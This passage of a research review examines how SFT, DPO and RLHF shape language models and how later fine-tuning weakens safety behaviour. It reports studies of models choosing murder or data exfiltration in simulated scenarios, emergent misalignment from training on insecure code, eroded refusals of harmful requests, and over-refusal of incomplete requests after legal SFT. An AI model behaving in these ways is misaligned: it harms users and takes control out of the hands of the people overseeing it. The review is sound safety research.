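Mukherjee and colleagues, who count DPO as reinforcement learning, repeated two of the training runs but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models' weights matched the old ones to within 0.0001, and their test scores were as good or better. Updating this small set of weights is therefore enough to produce the whole effect of the training.

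Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sparse changes may explain why reinforcement learning preserves a model's pretrained abilities better than SFT does. This explanation concerns how reinforcement learning affects earlier training, and leaves open how later training affects the results of reinforcement learning. Because SFT changes nearly every weight, one might infer that it should overwrite the few that reinforcement learning adjusted, which would make alignment training fragile, but they don't draw that conclusion.

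The number of changed weights is also a poor measure of how easily later training can undo a behaviour. Later training can change a model's output without reversing the earlier weight changes, however many there were, as Glass and colleagues' experiment with SOLAR illustrated.

Some of the "unchanged" weights may have moved too little to register. The checkpoints store weights in bfloat16, a number format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that moves by less than half that distance rounds back to its old value. Developers often use lower learning rates for reinforcement learning and DPO than for SFT, which could explain part of the contrast.

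Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments suggest that the training data is the main reason weight changes are sparse. SFT on correct answers sampled from the model itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning only lowered the unchanged share from 69.8% to 68.8%. Sparse changes are therefore a sign that a model was trained on text close to what it already writes. On-policy RLHF does this by design, and SFT can do it too. It is unknown whether sparse changes are easier to undo than dense ones.

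### Opinions mostly come from SFT

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models' opinions through post-training and found that SFT shaped those opinions much more than preference training usually did. This is a more direct problem for the claim that style and values come from the same training.

They wrote 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, by adapting prompts from people in 75 countries. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. A model's value on a topic $T$ is the average of these judgements,

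$$v_\theta(T)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[p(s\mid x,y,T)\big]_{s\in\{\text{support},\,\text{neutral},\,\text{oppose}\}},$$

where $x$ is a question on the topic, $y$ is the model's answer and $p$ is the probability that GPT-4o gives to the stance $s$. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

Four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models went through SFT on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. Both datasets taught the models opinions, although neither is meant to. WildChat raised the probability that the 3-billion-parameter Llama model would take a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and most of that change came in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15 and left neutrality almost unchanged. The models learned the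 slant of their data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues then did preference training on standard datasets, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive stance changed with one of these datasets.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
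|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

They describe these changes as minimal, which is fair for DPO but understates the other results in the table. Shifts of 0.20 and 0.27 are larger than the one Alpaca produced on immigration, and neutral answers became less likely in all nine cases. SFT set most of the models' opinions, but preference training also changed them.

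Preference training had less effect on opinions largely because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets rarely took different sides. They differed mostly in verbosity, tone and writing style. When Bhatia and colleagues made their own dataset, in which one answer in each pair supported a position and the other opposed it, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. PPO still changed almost nothing. The researchers attribute this to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more change.

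This evidence supports one part of the argument from style to values, that preference training shapes style, since the preference pairs mainly train style. But if opinions come mostly from other data at another stage, losing the style need not mean losing the opinions. Still, a model that acquires an opinion in the first tenth of one supervised fine-tuning (SFT) run could plausibly lose it in the next. Bhatia and colleagues started from pretrained models, so their results don't show how well a finished chat model's opinions would survive narrow fine-tuning. Opinions on political questions are also only one part of what people mean by a model's values.

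### How much of Gemini's safety came from SFT

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from June 2026, extends the point to safety and to much larger models. The researchers applied only the SFT part of Gemini's post-training to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had gone through every stage, including reinforcement learning.

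The two kinds of model scored similarly across the tests, which covered unsafe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless ones, choices in ethical dilemmas, cheating on a programming task, and behaviour on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn against assuming it holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

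One reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning might be bad at teaching safety, in which case the result is specific to one company's training method. Another objection is that the tests might miss the properties that reinforcement learning does change. A different reader asked how much of the effect came from pretraining. The comparison can't measure this because both kinds of model had the same pretraining.

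It was also unclear what counts as SFT, because SFT data can include answers from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The new model could then learn by imitation behaviour that originated in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B acquired much of its style in roughly this way, by distillation from larger models.

SFT can also pass on traits that are hard to find in its data. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing the examples that show an unwanted trait, such as a tendency to get the date wrong, often doesn't remove it from the trained model. So a developer can't always tell from reading a dataset which behaviours it will instil, and may not be able to tell which it will erode.

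### An experiment that would settle the role of RLHF

Neither the subnetwork results nor the work on SFT shows whether behaviours trained by RLHF are more fragile than those trained by other methods. A direct test would use different methods to train the same behaviour into copies of one model, then apply the same narrow fine-tuning to every copy.

The behaviour should be harmless and rare in the starting model. Ending advice with a question about the reader's circumstances would do. Researchers would train three copies:

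- by SFT on answers from another model that show the behaviour;
- by SFT on the starting model's own answers, keeping only those that show it;
- by reinforcement learning with a reward for showing it.

The researchers would then train all three on the same short facts with the same settings and measure how often the behaviour still appeared in answers to unrelated requests. Comparing the two SFT copies would show the effect of who wrote their training answers. Any difference between the copy trained on its own answers and the one trained by reinforcement learning would come mainly from the training method.

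The behaviour would have to start out equally strong in each copy, which is hard to judge from percentages alone. Suppose it appears in 95% of one copy's answers and 99.9% of another's, so that both look thoroughly trained. If the narrow fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of the behaviour by 3 in each, the first copy drops to 49% and the second only to 98%. The second would seem far more robust just because it had been trained for longer. Researchers would need to compare changes in log-odds, or stop training with each method when the behaviour reached the same level.

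The same design could test whether refusals fade as quickly as style. Each copy could learn an invented refusal, such as declining to discuss chess, alongside the closing question. If the two faded at the same rate, results on style would be a reasonable guide to refusals, at least simple ones like this.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

The existing evidence on refusals comes from finished chat models. The best-known early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), includes a test of what happens when a well-meaning customer fine-tunes a model on ordinary data. The test used Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with datasets including Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers.

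To measure safety, the researchers wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Both models became less safe after training on ordinary data, though the decline was smaller than with data designed to cause harm. Meta had trained one of them, Llama-2-7B-Chat, with repeated rounds of RLHF that included safety data. Its decline shows that harmless SFT can weaken refusals in a model trained with RLHF, although this model had also learned safety through SFT.

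Qi and colleagues suggest that refusals may decline because the model forgets its safety training, or because training for usefulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. The second explanation fits the idea that models learn what their training answers have in common. Nearly every Alpaca answer does what the instruction asks, so a model trained on Alpaca could learn to comply with every request, much as other models learned to answer every request in one sentence. Training on data with no instructions to obey, such as labelled film reviews, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model is forgetting its safety training, refusals should decline after this training too.

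None of these datasets is narrow, since Alpaca and Dolly cover many subjects and kinds of answer. Thede and colleagues provide further evidence that refusals can erode without narrow data. They compared legal data with the same amount of general data, and the general data weakened refusal of unsafe requests more. A developer who broadens a dataset to protect the model's style could therefore still weaken its refusals.

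Their main results show refusals moving in both directions:

| Test | Training | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | Legal DPO | Qwen3 −1.1%, Llama 3 −7.1% |
| Attempting incomplete requests | Legal SFT | Llama 3 −17.5%, Gemma 3 −54.9% |

The first test used 200 harmful requests, so even the Llama figure amounts to at most about 14 requests per model, and the Qwen figure to about two. For the second test, the researchers took long prompts that ended with a question and removed the question by cutting the last 100 tokens. A good response would point out that something was missing and try to help. After SFT, Llama and Gemma refused much more often, mostly in the small and medium-sized models.

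The two results come from different training methods, so they don't show that one model became both laxer and stricter. They do count against the idea that a chat model has a single habit of refusing that fine-tuning wears away. If it did, SFT should have made the models more willing to attempt incomplete requests. Part of the increase in refusals might be stylistic, because a model that has become terse may say it can't answer where it used to ask what the user wanted.

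Thede and colleagues caution that such changes are not always harmful. More refusals of incomplete requests could frustrate someone exploring an idea but be a sensible precaution in legal work. Weaker refusal of dangerous requests is harder to defend in any setting.

Legal DPO reduced the Llama models' verbosity far less than SFT did, but it still weakened their refusals of unsafe requests. Someone who judged the DPO training only by answer length would have thought it almost harmless.

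### A trained behaviour that washed out

In July 2026, de la Fuente and Conmy used two published versions of Qwen3-32B to test something closer to conduct than refusal, which takes one decision at the start of an answer. Both versions had learned to apply a philosophy of impermanence meant to make the model less self-interested. One learned it only through SFT on Claude's answers. The other first went through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, on synthetic documents based on the same philosophy.

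The measure was how often the model chose murder in one set of simulated scenarios and exfiltration, the secret transfer of data, in another. The original Qwen3-32B did so in roughly 40% to 46% of cases, and the philosophy training cut this sharply. The experimenters then trained both versions further on answers to generic requests that had nothing to do with the philosophy. They expressed the damage as the share of the improvement that disappeared:

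$$\frac{m_{\text{later}}-m_{\text{trained}}}{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{trained}}},$$

where $m$ is the average rate of misconduct. At the worst point, the version trained by SFT alone had lost 88% of its improvement and the version with midtraining had lost 39%. To put this in concrete terms, suppose that training had cut misconduct from 40% to 10%. Losing 88% of that improvement would bring the rate back up to about 36%, while losing 39% would bring it to about 22%.

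Meanwhile, scores on difficult science questions recovered, so a developer who tracked only ability would have seen the model improve and missed that the effects of its alignment training were disappearing.

The 88% result is less general than it appears. It comes from a single training run for each version. The experimenters continued training the same LoRA correction, which in a separate comparison eroded the behaviour more than training a new correction or updating all the weights. The original behaviour came from SFT and the later data were not narrow, so the test can't show how well behaviour trained with RLHF would hold up under narrow fine-tuning.

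The choice of later training data, which the student model itself wrote, may explain much of the damage. If the student wrote those answers before it learned the philosophy, as in the same researchers' replay experiments, then the later training was teaching it to behave as it used to. Replay preserves the behavior of whichever model wrote the answers. In the replay experiments, misconduct was 4% when the original model's answers were mixed in from the start, and 41% in an earlier run that added them only afterwards.

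Developers using replay methods such as InstructReplay should therefore sample the general answers from a model that already has the behaviour they want to keep. The released chat model is a suitable source for preserving its ordinary style, but it rarely has reason to refuse general requests, so its answers to them may do little to preserve its refusals.

The reason midtraining helped is uncertain. Learning the philosophy from documents as well as conversations may connect it to more of the model's knowledge, so that training on ordinary conversations disturbs less of it. The midtrained version may also have simply learned the behaviour more strongly, in which case the same loss of log-odds would have a less visible effect on its answers.

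### Do models revert to their pretraining?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a general explanation for why alignment is fragile. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment, and they argue that a disturbed model keeps its fit to the larger dataset at the expense of the smaller one, a property they call elasticity.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. Let $\mathcal{D}_1$ be the pretraining data, $\mathcal{D}_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $\mathcal{D}_3$ a still smaller set of new data. As $\mathcal{D}_3$ grows, the model compresses both older datasets less well. Write $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for its normalised compression rates on them, where higher is worse. Then

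$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|},\qquad l=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "of the same order as". If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data should deteriorate roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one does most of the stretching.

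The theorem's main weakness is that it describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas real training is sequential. During fine-tuning the model no longer sees the pretraining data, so the loss doesn't reward it for continuing to fit that data. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, an assumption Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

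In the first of two tests, they saved three checkpoints during SFT and had each write answers. They then compared training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers with training the earlier checkpoint on the later one's. Training on the earlier checkpoint's answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from substantial (0.227 against 0.323) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The earlier checkpoints might just have written more predictable text, which would be easier for any model to learn. In that case, the lower loss would not show that models tend to return to their earlier behaviour.

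In the second test, the researchers looked for what they call rebound. They trained models to continue film reviews positively, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on negative reviews. Positivity fell fastest in the models trained on the largest number of positive examples, and then levelled off. A similar test with safe and unsafe answers gave the same pattern, and the initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But in both tests the later data directly opposed the earlier data, so the results show how quickly a model can learn the opposite of what it was taught, not how quickly it forgets its earlier training while learning something unrelated.

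Elasticity is also a poor fit for the evidence on answer style. A model that reverted to its pretraining should continue text instead of answering, but SmolLM3's eight-word reply about voting was a direct answer in the format of its new training data. The prediction about size has mixed support, since Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how much it lost. Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that alignment has some resistance to change, because opinions learned in SFT largely survived PPO on data that favored opposing opinions.

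### When narrow data adds a trait

In all these cases, fine-tuning weakens something the model had learned. Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, is a different failure. They trained chat models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

Weakened refusals would explain why a model helps with a dangerous request, but not why it gives dangerous advice to someone who asks an innocent question. Betley and colleagues found that their models behaved differently from models whose refusals had been trained away. The apparent intent behind the data also mattered. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the models did not become broadly misaligned, although the code was just as flawed.

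Training a model in one field doesn't always change how it answers questions in others. de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions that put the final answer in a box, and the model boxed only about 10% of its answers to other questions. When each training solution began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the figure rose to 94.5%. An irrelevant sentence saying that the question belonged to a larger set of problems raised it to 62.5%, which the experimenters could not explain.

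If one irrelevant sentence can make that much difference, a dataset's subject poorly predicts how far its effects will spread. Evaluators need separate tests for lost behaviours and new ones. Harmful requests test whether a model still refuses, but a model that refuses all of them could still give bad advice when someone asks how to settle an argument with a neighbour.
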